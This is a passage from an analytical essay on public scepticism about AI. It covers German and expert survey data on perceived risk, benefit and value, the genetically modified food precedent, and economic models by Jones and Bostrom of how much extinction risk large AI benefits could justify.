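With answers converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the scenarios averaged +34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for value. These averages are a poor measure of how Germans feel about AI, because many of the scenarios, such as misuse by criminals, are plainly bad. Scenarios that seemed riskier also tended to seem less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.524. Perceived likelihood had no significant relationship with value, so people's expectations of AI were largely separate from their evaluations of it in this survey.

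Brauner and colleagues compared the influence of risk and benefit using multiple regression, which estimates how value changes with benefit when risk stays the same, and with risk when benefit stays the same. The standardised coefficient was +0.672 for benefit and −0.490 for risk. These figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings are spread. If two scenarios seem equally risky, but one is a standard deviation higher in perceived benefit, we should expect its value to be about 0.67 standard deviations higher.

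In the survey's own units, a standard deviation of the scenarios' average benefit ratings is about 20 points, and the expected difference in value is about 14 points. Two of the scenarios happen to illustrate this well:

| Within ten years, AI ... | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs companies | +48.6 | −17.3 | −34.2 |
| becomes part of the human body | +48.8 | +0.9 | −21.2 |

People saw almost the same risk in both, but they rated AI in the body 18 points higher for benefit and 13 points higher for value, very close to what the regression predicts. They still viewed it negatively, because a moderate difference in benefit doesn't cancel out a high perceived risk.

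Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.5 percent of the differences in value between scenarios. Brauner and colleagues conclude that demonstrating AI's benefits is key to more positive attitudes, but that managing the risks is also crucial. Their remedy, at least, is close to the one that would follow if scepticism came from a failure to imagine AI's benefits.

### Do experts weigh risk differently?

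In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) put the same scenarios to 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany, and compared their answers with those of the public sample from the earlier study. The size of the public sample is 1,110 in the summary but 1,100 in the results. Because the two studies share most of their data, the second doesn't independently confirm what the first found about the public.

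The experts saw less risk (+19.3 on average) and more benefit (+15.3) than the public, but their average value rating was still slightly negative, at −4.0. Some of the largest differences concerned ordinary benefits. Experts gave "creates many jobs" a value of +44.0, while the public gave it −4.9. For AI that decides on medical treatments, the values were +38.5 from experts and −15.1 from the public.

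Brauner and colleagues ran the regression in two ways. They first averaged each person's ratings to test whether people who see more risk in AI overall also value it less. They then averaged each scenario's ratings, as in the earlier study, to test whether people place less value on the scenarios they see as riskier.

| Comparison | Group | Coefficient for benefit | Coefficient for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
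| Between people | Public | +0.703 | −0.361 |
| Between people | Experts | +0.623 | −0.195 |
| Between scenarios | Public | +0.710 | −0.504 |
| Between scenarios | Experts | +0.795 | −0.483 |

The public's coefficients for scenarios differ slightly from +0.672 and −0.490 because the earlier analysis also allowed risk and benefit to interact.

People who saw AI as riskier tended to value it less, but this link was about half as strong among experts as among the public. An expert who sees AI in general as risky may therefore still value it fairly highly. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI makes experts less sensitive to its risks. But when scenarios were compared, experts marked down the risky ones about as heavily as everyone else did, so it would be misleading to say simply that experts care less about risk.

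Across people, perceived risk and benefit were also less strongly correlated among experts (−0.295) than among the public (−0.639). We would expect this if experts relied less on a single feeling about AI, and it is consistent with many AI researchers telling AI Impacts that both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were possible. But the correlation across scenarios was about the same in both groups. The expert sample was also small, and Brauner and colleagues recruited it partly through their own contacts, so it may not represent the field.

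### Which comes first?

The study measured what respondents believed about AI without changing it, so the coefficient of 0.67 can't show that people would value AI more if they saw more benefit in it. Seeing more benefit may make people like AI, but people who already like it may also rate it as more useful, and distrust of the companies involved could affect both ratings.

The imagination thesis holds only if perceived benefit causes a good part of the correlation. If the bus driver instead sees few benefits because he dislikes AI, a longer list of benefits would not change why he dislikes it.

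The "benefit" and "value" ratings may also reflect the same feeling. Their correlation across the scenarios was 0.904, which is very high for two supposedly different judgements. Each scenario's score is an average over a couple of hundred people, which removes much of the random variation and makes a high correlation easier to reach. But the correlation across people was nearly as high, at 0.869. If respondents who tick "useful" mostly mean that they like the idea, we would expect them to tick "positive" too.

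Some of the individual ratings look more like general reactions to AI than judgements about the scenario. The public gave a value of −9.5 to AI that "increases the wealth of many people" and −8.6 to AI that "increases social justice". Respondents were asked to assume that the development had come true when they rated its value, and it's hard to believe that Germans oppose social justice. They may have rejected the assumption, imagined AI bringing it about in some unpleasant way, or reacted to the mention of AI. The public also rated AI that creates valuable works of art as less useful than AI that destroys humanity. Respondents rated 15 scenarios quickly, with a single rating for each question, so some answers will be careless. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick impressions, not careful assessments.

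Other ratings show that people distinguished benefit from value. AI that learns faster than humans scored +21.6 for benefit but −3.6 for value, and AI that watches our behaviour in public scored +4.1 and −21.9. A single feeling can't explain these answers, because respondents saw some benefit in both scenarios and still didn't welcome them.

The choice of scenarios could also have created part of the link between risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues mention Berkson's paradox, in which selecting cases in a certain way produces a correlation that doesn't exist among all cases. Suppose they had left out every scenario that was neither very useful nor very risky, such as AI that sorts a company's old invoices. The remaining scenarios low in benefit would mostly be high in risk, so the two would seem opposed even if they were unrelated among everything AI might do. The choice of scenarios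 can't explain why people who saw more risk also saw less benefit, since each person was given scenarios at random.

The German survey also indirectly tests the imagination thesis. Brauner and colleagues measured openness, a personality trait that includes imagination, curiosity and a liking for new experiences. If scepticism came from a lack of imagination, more open people should have seen more benefit in AI. More open people thought the scenarios slightly more likely to happen, but openness did not correlate significantly with perceived benefit, perceived risk or value. This result does not support the thesis, although a short personality questionnaire is a crude measure of whether someone can picture life with advanced AI, and the scenarios included hardly any of the wider benefits.

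People who felt readier to understand and use AI saw somewhat more benefit (a correlation of 0.274) and somewhat less risk (−0.175). Learning about AI may have shown them what it was good for, or they may have learned about it because they already liked it.

The experiments on nuclear power, gas and preservatives are better evidence of cause, because the researchers randomly assigned what each person read. They show that information about benefits can modestly lower perceived risk. But those technologies were decades old, and participants read about familiar benefits, such as cheap and plentiful energy, rather than benefits like living to 150.

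### The precedent of genetically modified food

In the 1990s many experts thought that Europeans rejected genetically modified (GM) food because they exaggerated its risks. Governments and companies responded with better information about safety. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) argued that the experts had misunderstood the public, and that most opponents simply saw no benefit in GM food.

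The idea came from group discussions in ten European countries. Participants asked why anyone would modify food that was already good and wholesome when the shops were full of it, and why society should take any risk for something it didn't need. The same people were generally positive about medical uses of biotechnology, which they expected to relieve pain and cure illness.

Gaskell and colleagues then used a 1999 Eurobarometer survey of 17 countries. They grouped 4,524 respondents by whether they agreed that GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed risks to future generations, leaving out those who were neutral or didn't know.

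| Group | Sees benefit | Sees risk | Share of respondents | Would encourage GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | 27% |

Among people who saw a risk in GM food, support for it was three times as high if they also saw a benefit. Among people who saw no benefit, support was low whether or not they saw a risk. On these figures, persuading the sceptical group that GM food was safe would have made them about as supportive as the uninterested group, only 27 percent of whom were in favour.

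Gaskell and colleagues also found that perceived risk affected support more among people who saw benefits. Among those who strongly agreed that GM food would bring benefits, support differed by about 0.7 points between people who saw the least risk and those who saw the most. Among those who saw no benefit, the difference was about 0.3. They suggest that many people first ask whether a product offers anything new and barely consider the risks if it doesn't. They compare this with mobile phones, which spread quickly despite widely reported fears of brain damage because people found them useful.

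GM food is the closest precedent for the imagination thesis, since experts thought its benefits were obvious and the public didn't see them. But as with the AI surveys, the direction of causation is unclear. The sceptical group trusted the government, industry and shops less than the trade-off group did, and was less optimistic about technology in general. Some of its members may have disliked GM food for other reasons and then denied its benefits. In the focus groups that Hughes and Kitzinger studied, people objected to corporate profit and the lack of public consultation.

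Seeing little benefit in biotechnology may also have made people see more risk in it. Gaskell, in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, shows that across seven uses of biotechnology, perceived risk rose as perceived usefulness fell, and suggests that the lack of clear benefit to consumers may have heightened their concern. The later experiment by Efendic and colleagues counts against this, because reading about low benefits didn't increase perceived risk, even for food preservatives.

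Europeans probably hadn't failed to imagine anything, either. The promised benefits included lower costs for farmers, less pollution from pesticides and new crops to reduce hunger in developing countries. Shoppers may have overlooked the potential to reduce hunger, but they were largely right that the products offered them little. Improving the products might have been a more honest way to change their minds than describing the existing ones better.

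### How AI differs from GM food

Most Europeans in 1999 saw no use for GM food, whereas people already use AI widely. Most US adults in the Rutgers survey had used a major AI tool, and cures for disease ranked first among hopes in the Anthropic Public Record. Most Swedes who were ambivalent about AI still expected it to bring medical breakthroughs. Many AI sceptics therefore resemble Gaskell's trade-off group more than the sceptical group, because they see benefits but are still worried.

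In this respect AI looks more like the mobile phone, but people haven't come to favour it in the same way. Many more Americans have used AI tools than had in late 2024, yet Gallup found that attitudes had recently become less favourable. A benefit that people experience should be more convincing than one they have to imagine, so this counts against the view that seeing more benefits is enough to make people favour AI. Still, attitudes might have fallen even further if AI had been useless, and people can learn little about what advanced AI could do from using a chatbot to write emails.

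Gaskell and colleagues also note that using a phone is voluntary, whereas shoppers couldn't easily avoid GM ingredients without clear labels. People can avoid some uses of AI but not others. The bus driver can choose whether to use a chatbot but not whether his employer buys self-driving buses, and he may welcome the chatbot while opposing the buses.

If people judge AI as they judged GM food, pointing out more benefits would increase support, but it would also make perceived risk matter more. Someone who sees no use for advanced AI can dismiss it without thinking about the danger. Once she believes it could double her lifespan, she has a reason to ask what could go wrong. Brauner and colleagues looked for a similar interaction between perceived benefit and risk and found no significant one, but they compared scenarios, whereas Gaskell and colleagues compared people.

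## How much risk would a larger benefit justify?

A cure for cancer might make a given risk from AI worth accepting, though it wouldn't reduce that risk. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk would be acceptable, and their answers range from about a 1 percent chance of human extinction to more than 97 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what kind of benefit they assume, how they value it and whose lives they count.

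### The largest risk worth taking

Suppose everyone alive faces a single choice. They can keep life as it is, or they can build an AI that will either give them a much better life or kill them all. Economists measure how good an outcome is in units of utility. To value a gamble, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If extinction has a utility of zero and a probability of p, the gamble beats the status quo when

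(1 − p) × U(good outcome) > U(status quo)

which is the same as

p < 1 − U(status quo) / U(good outcome)

If the good outcome is twice as good as present life, the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 50 percent. If it is a quarter better, the limit is 20 percent.

To use the formula, we need to know how much better a richer or longer life would be. Let a person's income today be 1 and the utility of her life be 5, which means she values a year of life at five times a year's income. Extra money matters less to her as she gets richer, but economists disagree about how quickly its value falls. With logarithmic utility, 5 + ln(income), every doubling of income adds the same amount. With the more curved utility 6 − 1/income, every doubling adds half as much as the last, so her utility never reaches 6.

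| Good outcome | Log utility | Acceptable risk | More curved utility | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the income | 5.7 | 12% | 5.5 | 9% |
| Ten times the income | 7.3 | 32% | 5.9 | 15% |
| A hundred times the income | 9.6 | 48% | 5.99 | 17% |
| Unlimited income | Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 6 | 17% |
| Today's income, twice the lifespan | 10 | 50% | 10 | 50% |

On the more curved scale, all the wealth that AI could ever create justifies about a third of the risk that a second lifetime would. Money can improve each year only up to a limit, whereas a second lifetime doubles the number of years. A second lifetime alone would justify a 50 percent risk, and adding ten times the income would raise that only to 58 percent.

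The kind of benefit a person has in mind can therefore matter more than its size. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10 percent. A takeover might not kill everyone, but suppose the risk of extinction were 10 percent and the only alternative were never to build advanced AI. On the more curved scale, a bus driver who expected AI to double his income should refuse, and one who expected it to double his lifespan should accept. This gives the imagination thesis some support as a claim about what people ought to think, since the first driver could be refusing a good bet because he pictures the benefits too narrowly. But imagining an ever larger economy would barely change the answer.

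New mental capacities are harder to place in the table, because the limit of 6 applies to what money can do for a person with a human body and mind. If another mode of existence were twice as good as present life, year for year, it would score 10 and justify as much risk as a second lifetime. Bostrom and Agar disagree about whether any life could be that much better for people now alive.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

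The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In his simpler model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year instead of the usual 2, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it.

Another year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts that ratio at about six for the average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000. He then varies γ (gamma), which sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Log utility has a γ of 1, and the more curved utility in the table above has a γ of 2.

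| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Once the AI has made people rich, they stop using it because they have more to lose and less use for more money. With log utility, their willingness to take the risk falls so slowly that they accept a one in three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

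If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, people should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three values γ takes, because the growth is then worth only five times the risk, and a year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption. Jones says that his two risk figures are "completely made up", yet with log utility, raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent cuts the recommended use of the AI from forty years to none.

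### What a longer life adds

Jones's other model is closer to the single gamble, because the whole risk comes at the moment when society adopts AI. It also allows AI to save lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and in some versions people live for 200 years. These are the largest risks of extinction that would be worth taking:

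| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more extinction risk than fast growth does, but longer lives justify a risk of between a quarter and a third. Jones explains that death rates are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both determine how long people can expect to live, whereas extra money adds less and less to utility as people get richer.

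The limit of 7.1 percent for infinite consumption is well below the 17 percent in the earlier table. Jones values a year of life at six times consumption instead of five, which lowers the limit to about 14 percent. Ordinary growth accounts for the rest of the fall, because people who turn down the gamble will still get much richer, only more slowly. So a benefit that would eventually arrive without AI is a weaker reason to gamble on AI. A second century of life also justifies a risk of less than 50 percent here, because Jones gives less weight to more distant years.

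In his model, without AI, income still grows but the death rate stays constant, so every extra year of life counts as a benefit of AI. If ordinary research would also have extended lives, the limits for 200-year lives are too high.

Giving the distant future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on the benefit. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would destroy a future that people now value more. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because later generations would live longer as well. This second result depends heavily on the choice being between AI now and no AI ever. Someone who cared that much about later generations would surely ask whether they could have longer lives at a much lower risk of extinction.

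In later work, Jones has become more doubtful that the growth would come quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that "weak links", the tasks that machines still can't do, hold an economy back, so growth won't take off until AI can do nearly all of them. The dangers could come sooner, because a criminal could use an AI that excels only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

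### Paying for safety

*The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out the possibility of making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much of national income people should spend on reducing the danger.

He starts with the COVID pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of their national income, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. US government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

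People should pay that much only if the money works. Jones shows that the amount spent on safety, as a ratio to what people consume, should equal three quantities multiplied together:

- how effective the spending is, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, for which he assumes a low figure of 0.01
- the size of the risk, for which he takes 1 percent
- the value of the rest of a person's life, which is about 180 times a year's consumption.

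The result is 1.8 percent. In Jones's fuller model, where people face a 1 percent risk over ten years and safety work could remove up to half of it, they should spend 15.8 percent of national income on that work every year for the decade. When he tries many combinations of assumptions, the average is above 8 percent, and in most cases the figure is at least 1 percent. He leaves future generations out of all these figures. People should spend nothing only where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

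A larger benefit raises the last of the three quantities. If AI will make people's lives longer and richer, they lose more by dying before that happens, so they should pay more to avoid it. Jones notes that faster growth from AI would push the value of life above 180, although his calculations don't include this. Someone who expects large benefits from AI therefore has a stronger reason to spend money on safety than someone who expects small ones.

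### The option to wait

People can also accept a delay in exchange for more safety. Suppose that building advanced AI today carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and that waiting would lower the risk to 5 percent. Suppose too that the good outcome, worth V, is so much better than present life that the years before it hardly count.

1. Going ahead now is worth 0.90 × V.
2. If the delay destroys a share d of the good outcome's value, waiting is worth 0.95 × (1 − d) × V.
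3. V appears in both, so it cancels. Waiting is better if d is less than 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3 percent.

A future a thousand times better than the present and a future a million times better therefore justify the same wait. A huge benefit justifies almost any risk if the only alternative is never building AI. If AI could be built later instead, the choice depends on how much risk waiting removes and what share of the benefit it forfeits.

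The share of the benefit lost to delay depends on why the benefit is large. If it is large because it will last for a billion years, a ten-year delay loses about one part in a hundred million of it, so even a tiny reduction in risk is worth the wait. But if life will be marvellous for people now alive, and that is why the benefit is large, the share lost with each year of delay is the share of those people who die that year.

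In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even more risk, presumably because old age will kill them if they wait too long. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model. In 2025 he found a mistake in his code, and correcting it reversed the answer in some cases, making a pause the best choice.

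### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has argued both for patience and for speed. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he argued for patience by counting everybody who might ever live. Very advanced technology could support enormous numbers of happy people across many galaxies, so every year of delay means that vast numbers of good lives never happen. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction wastes them all. He estimated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

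This is the strongest form of the argument that large benefits favour caution. It depends on the assumption that creating a happy person is a benefit in much the same way as helping someone who already exists. Bostrom pointed out at the time that anyone who rejects this assumption has more reason to want speed, because the people they care about are going to die.

More than twenty years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He calculates that people could expect to live for about 1,400 years if AI kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching superintelligence at once would then raise life expectancy at any risk below 1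 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Even if AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then considers the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The best length of delay depends on how dangerous AI is today and how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
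|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The wait is shorter when progress is fast, because the work is soon done, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting gains little. In some versions of the model, people care less about years that are further off, which usually lengthens the wait. In others, life after superintelligence is better as well as longer, which shortens the wait, but this effect soon levels off. Bostrom notes that making the new life 10,000 times better than the old one would change the best date little more than a modest improvement would. Beyond a certain point, imagining a better future makes almost no difference to when people should want it to arrive.

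The short waits depend a good deal on one simplification. Bostrom gives people an average of 40 more years by assuming that 2.5 percent of them die every year, starting now. The world's actual death rate is about 0.8 percent a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. If we put 0.8 percent into his formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years. Large improvements in the quality of life would shorten the wait again, but on these figures the case for hurrying over the next decade is much weaker than it looks.

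Bostrom suggests developing advanced AI quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before putting it to general use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He also warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or becoming a permanent ban, and he says the models alone don't support any particular policy.

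The future could be magnificent according to both the 2003 and 2026 papers, but their conclusions differ so much because they count different people. Two readers could therefore fully accept Bostrom's description of utopia and still disagree about whether to wait ten years or ten million years.

### Having more to lose

If large benefits can be a reason for caution, some people who hear about them should become more worried about losing them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested something close to this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked 1,251 British adults to consider three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. The philosopher Derek Parfit had devised a similar comparison.

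Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater. A person who thinks mainly of the victims will choose the gap between no deaths and 80 percent, because it represents more deaths. Someone who thinks mainly of humanity's future will choose the gap between 80 and 100 percent, because the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild. The table gives the share who chose the second gap.

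| What participants read | UK adults | US adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| A description of a long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The description was only a few sentences long and presented a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression. The share was much higher than with the simple reminder, so the quality of the future mattered to people as well as its length. But in this version the researchers also told people that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may explain some of the increase.

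In a separate sample of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51). Expecting a better future can therefore make people more concerned about losing it. This complicates attempts to reduce scepticism about AI by describing its benefits, since a listener who comes to believe in 200-year lives may become both keener on AI and more anxious that nobody should rush it.

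The affect heuristic works in the other direction, because people who read about a technology's benefits tend to rate it as less risky. Both effects could occur in the same person, so someone who reads a description of utopia might think extinction less likely but worse. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger for AI. Schubert and colleagues didn't mention AI in the three outcomes they described, and they measured how bad extinction seemed, not what anyone should do about it.

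People who consider extinction worse may still not want to do more to prevent it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American in one sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but said it would have to be 30 percent before preventing it became society's highest priority. In another study, they gave people a 10- to 15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of an event by what is at stake. Most learned the method, yet they gave extinction the same priority relative to health care, education and other issues as people who had no lesson. They may not have seen how to apply the method to extinction, or they may set their priorities in some other way.

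### Who agreed to the operation?

Bostrom's patient chooses surgery for herself, but one group of people could launch superintelligence on behalf of eight billion others, who might disagree sharply about how much risk to accept. In Jones's table, someone with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a 35 percent risk of extinction for fast growth, while someone with a γ of 3 would accept 1.9 percent. They can't both have the AI they prefer. If everyone had to agree, the most cautious person would decide for the rest, but if any capable company could go ahead alone, the decision would fall to the company most willing to take the risk.

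People also disagree because their circumstances differ. Jones expects the poor to accept more risk than the rich, because extra money does more for them. In Bostrom's model, the old and the sick also gain from accepting more risk, because they have less time to wait. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. But he allows that people may not want what is best for them in his model, because they may think AI is more dangerous or care about their grandchildren. In *full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although he is 58 and has less time to wait than most people. He thinks that AI might kill him before he reaches 65.

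The formula also assumes that the person who bears the risk gets the benefit. If the bus driver thinks the owners of AI will keep the gains, the good outcome is worth 5 units to him, the same as the status quo, and he should accept no risk. He could believe everything Amodei predicts about medicine and still reach that answer if he doubted he could afford the treatment.

Future people are a separate problem, since nobody can ask for their consent. Some people hold that extinction wrongs only those it kills, because people who never exist can't miss anything. Others think the loss of all later generations is by far the worst thing about it. Modellers have to choose between these views. Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify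 more caution. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on future generations alone, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of existing citizens, already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes.

These utilities also probably can't be measured. The $10 million value of a life reflects how people behave when the risks are tiny. A worker who wants an extra $1,000 to face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is pricing her life at $10 million, but she might refuse a 30 percent chance of death no matter how much money she was offered. The 50 percent figure for a doubled lifespan has a similar weakness. Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin to decide between dying now and doubling the years they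 have left. If most of us would refuse, a second lifetime is worth less to us than the first. In the survey by Hornsey and colleagues, the median person offered eternal youth chose to live to 120, so 1,400 years may be worth far less to many people than the simplest calculation implies.

Using extinction, valued at zero, as the bad outcome also leaves out worse possibilities. If the bad outcome were a life of misery worth −5 units, the acceptable risk for a doubled lifespan would fall from 50 to 33 percent.

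Estimates of a benefit's value are least reliable when the benefit is hardest to imagine. We have some idea what another forty healthy years would be worth because we have already lived healthy years. If L. A. Paul is right about transformative experiences, people can't know what a radically different mind would be worth to them until they have one. An enthusiast might guess 1,000 units and a sceptic 4. If present life is worth 5 units, the enthusiast should accept a 99 percent risk of extinction to get the new mind, and the sceptic should accept no risk.

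## What else explains public scepticism?

The bus driver may have a good idea of what AI could do for people and still oppose it. He might expect the money to go to somebody else, worry about what chatbots are doing to his children's minds, or distrust the people in charge. Any of these could explain his scepticism without a failure of imagination, though he could also have these concerns and fail to imagine the benefits.

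All these worries are common in surveys, but that alone doesn't show that they make people sceptical. If a worry explains scepticism, people who have it should be more sceptical than people who don't. Some popular explanations look weaker when we compare groups this way.

### Growth without jobs

Americans tend to expect AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports the first results of a monthly index by the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, which surveyed more than 7,300 US adults online in October 2026. The index covers AI's effects on quality of life, society, jobs and growth, along with support for AI development and for new data centres. Overall sentiment was 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones only on growth, by 10 points. On job creation, negative answers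 led by 30.4 points.

These respondents recognised a large benefit and were still negative about AI overall. Berkowitz sees a gap between how people think AI will affect society and how they think it will affect them personally. But widespread job losses would affect society too, and many people who expect mass unemployment don't expect to lose their own job. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 57 percent of the British public thought AI would destroy far more jobs than it created, but only 38 percent of workers were worried that it would replace them.

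King's College London also asked who would get the economic benefits. It surveyed 2,000 members of the public in April 2026, as well as 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers at businesses.

| View | Public | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits will go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Benefits will be shared fairly across society | 7% | 18% | 18% |
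| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 55% | 37% |
| Excited about new job opportunities from AI | 28% | 56% | 69% |
| AI companies should be closely regulated, even if this slows development | 66% | 63% | 66% |

Most employers expect the rich to gain the most from AI, yet most are also excited about the jobs it might bring. Among those who gave an opinion, 83 percent of the public and 62 percent of employers expected the benefits to go mainly to investors and large companies. The raw figures understate this difference because 22 percent of the public answered "don't know". Even so, people can believe that AI will increase inequality and still be enthusiastic about it, especially if they run a company and can hope to gain from it themselves.

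Fear for jobs can't explain why the students were more positive about AI than the public. The students were about as likely as the public to expect widespread unemployment, and more likely to think it would come fast enough to cause civil unrest (34 percent against 22). But 43 percent of them thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24 percent of the public.

People also may not expect to miss out personally. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. About a quarter thought AI would be mostly or very beneficial for society, and the same share thought so for themselves. If people mainly objected that others would get the benefits, we would expect more of them to see benefits for society than for themselves. Respondents seemed more worried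 about society than about their own prospects, since 49 percent thought AI mostly or very risky for society and only 24 percent thought so for themselves.

### A rigged economy

Blue Rose Research connects scepticism about AI with a wider belief that the economy is unfair. In its March 2026 report on AI and the cost of living, 64 percent of Americans agreed that things are "rigged for the elite". The report also found that 56 percent distrust leaders in government and technology when they say that AI's productivity will benefit everyone, and 67 percent distrust the assurance that AI won't cause widespread job losses. On this account, describing more benefits would do little to reduce scepticism, because people would distrust whoever described them.

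The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that favours technological innovation, disputes the report. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* describes it as a Democratic Party messaging document. The report's final results slide shows which kinds of video most increase support for Democrats. One video script warns that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

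ITIF also objects to the questions. In one, respondents chose whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs, even if this limits tech companies' profits, or help those companies innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Fifty-eight percent chose the workers and 20 percent the companies. ITIF is right that this is a false choice, since a government could do both, and the result is weak evidence of what people think about AI.

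Its charge that Blue Rose primed people to call the economy rigged is less convincing. Respondents could also answer that things are mostly fair if you work hard, and 26 percent did. Blue Rose asked this question in December 2025 and asked the AI questions in separate surveys in January and March. King's College London also found, using a plainer question, that people in Britain doubt AI will benefit everyone, so that finding doesn't depend on Blue Rose.

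Mentioning AI can change how people answer a survey question. In the March survey, 52 percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56 percent were concerned that this would happen because of AI. The second figure shouldn't be higher, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Mentioning AI seems to have made some people think of a danger they hadn't considered, or prompted them to express a general dislike of AI.

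Comparing political parties raises a more serious problem for Blue Rose's explanation. Eighty-eight percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters thought the country was rigged for the elite, compared with 41 percent of Trump's. If this belief were a major cause of scepticism about AI, Democrats should be much more sceptical than Republicans. Yet Eom and colleagues found that 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans rated AI's risks to society highly, while 27 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans rated its benefits highly. Republicans may have other reasons to dislike AI, but it would be quite a coincidence if those reasons offset such a large gap almost exactly.

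### Weaker minds and friendships

Pew Research Center asked people who rated AI's risks highly to explain why. The most common reason, given by 27 percent, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections. Another 18 percent mentioned false information, and 17 percent doubted that people could control AI. One woman wrote that overcoming hardships is essential to forming character, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry about a life made too easy.

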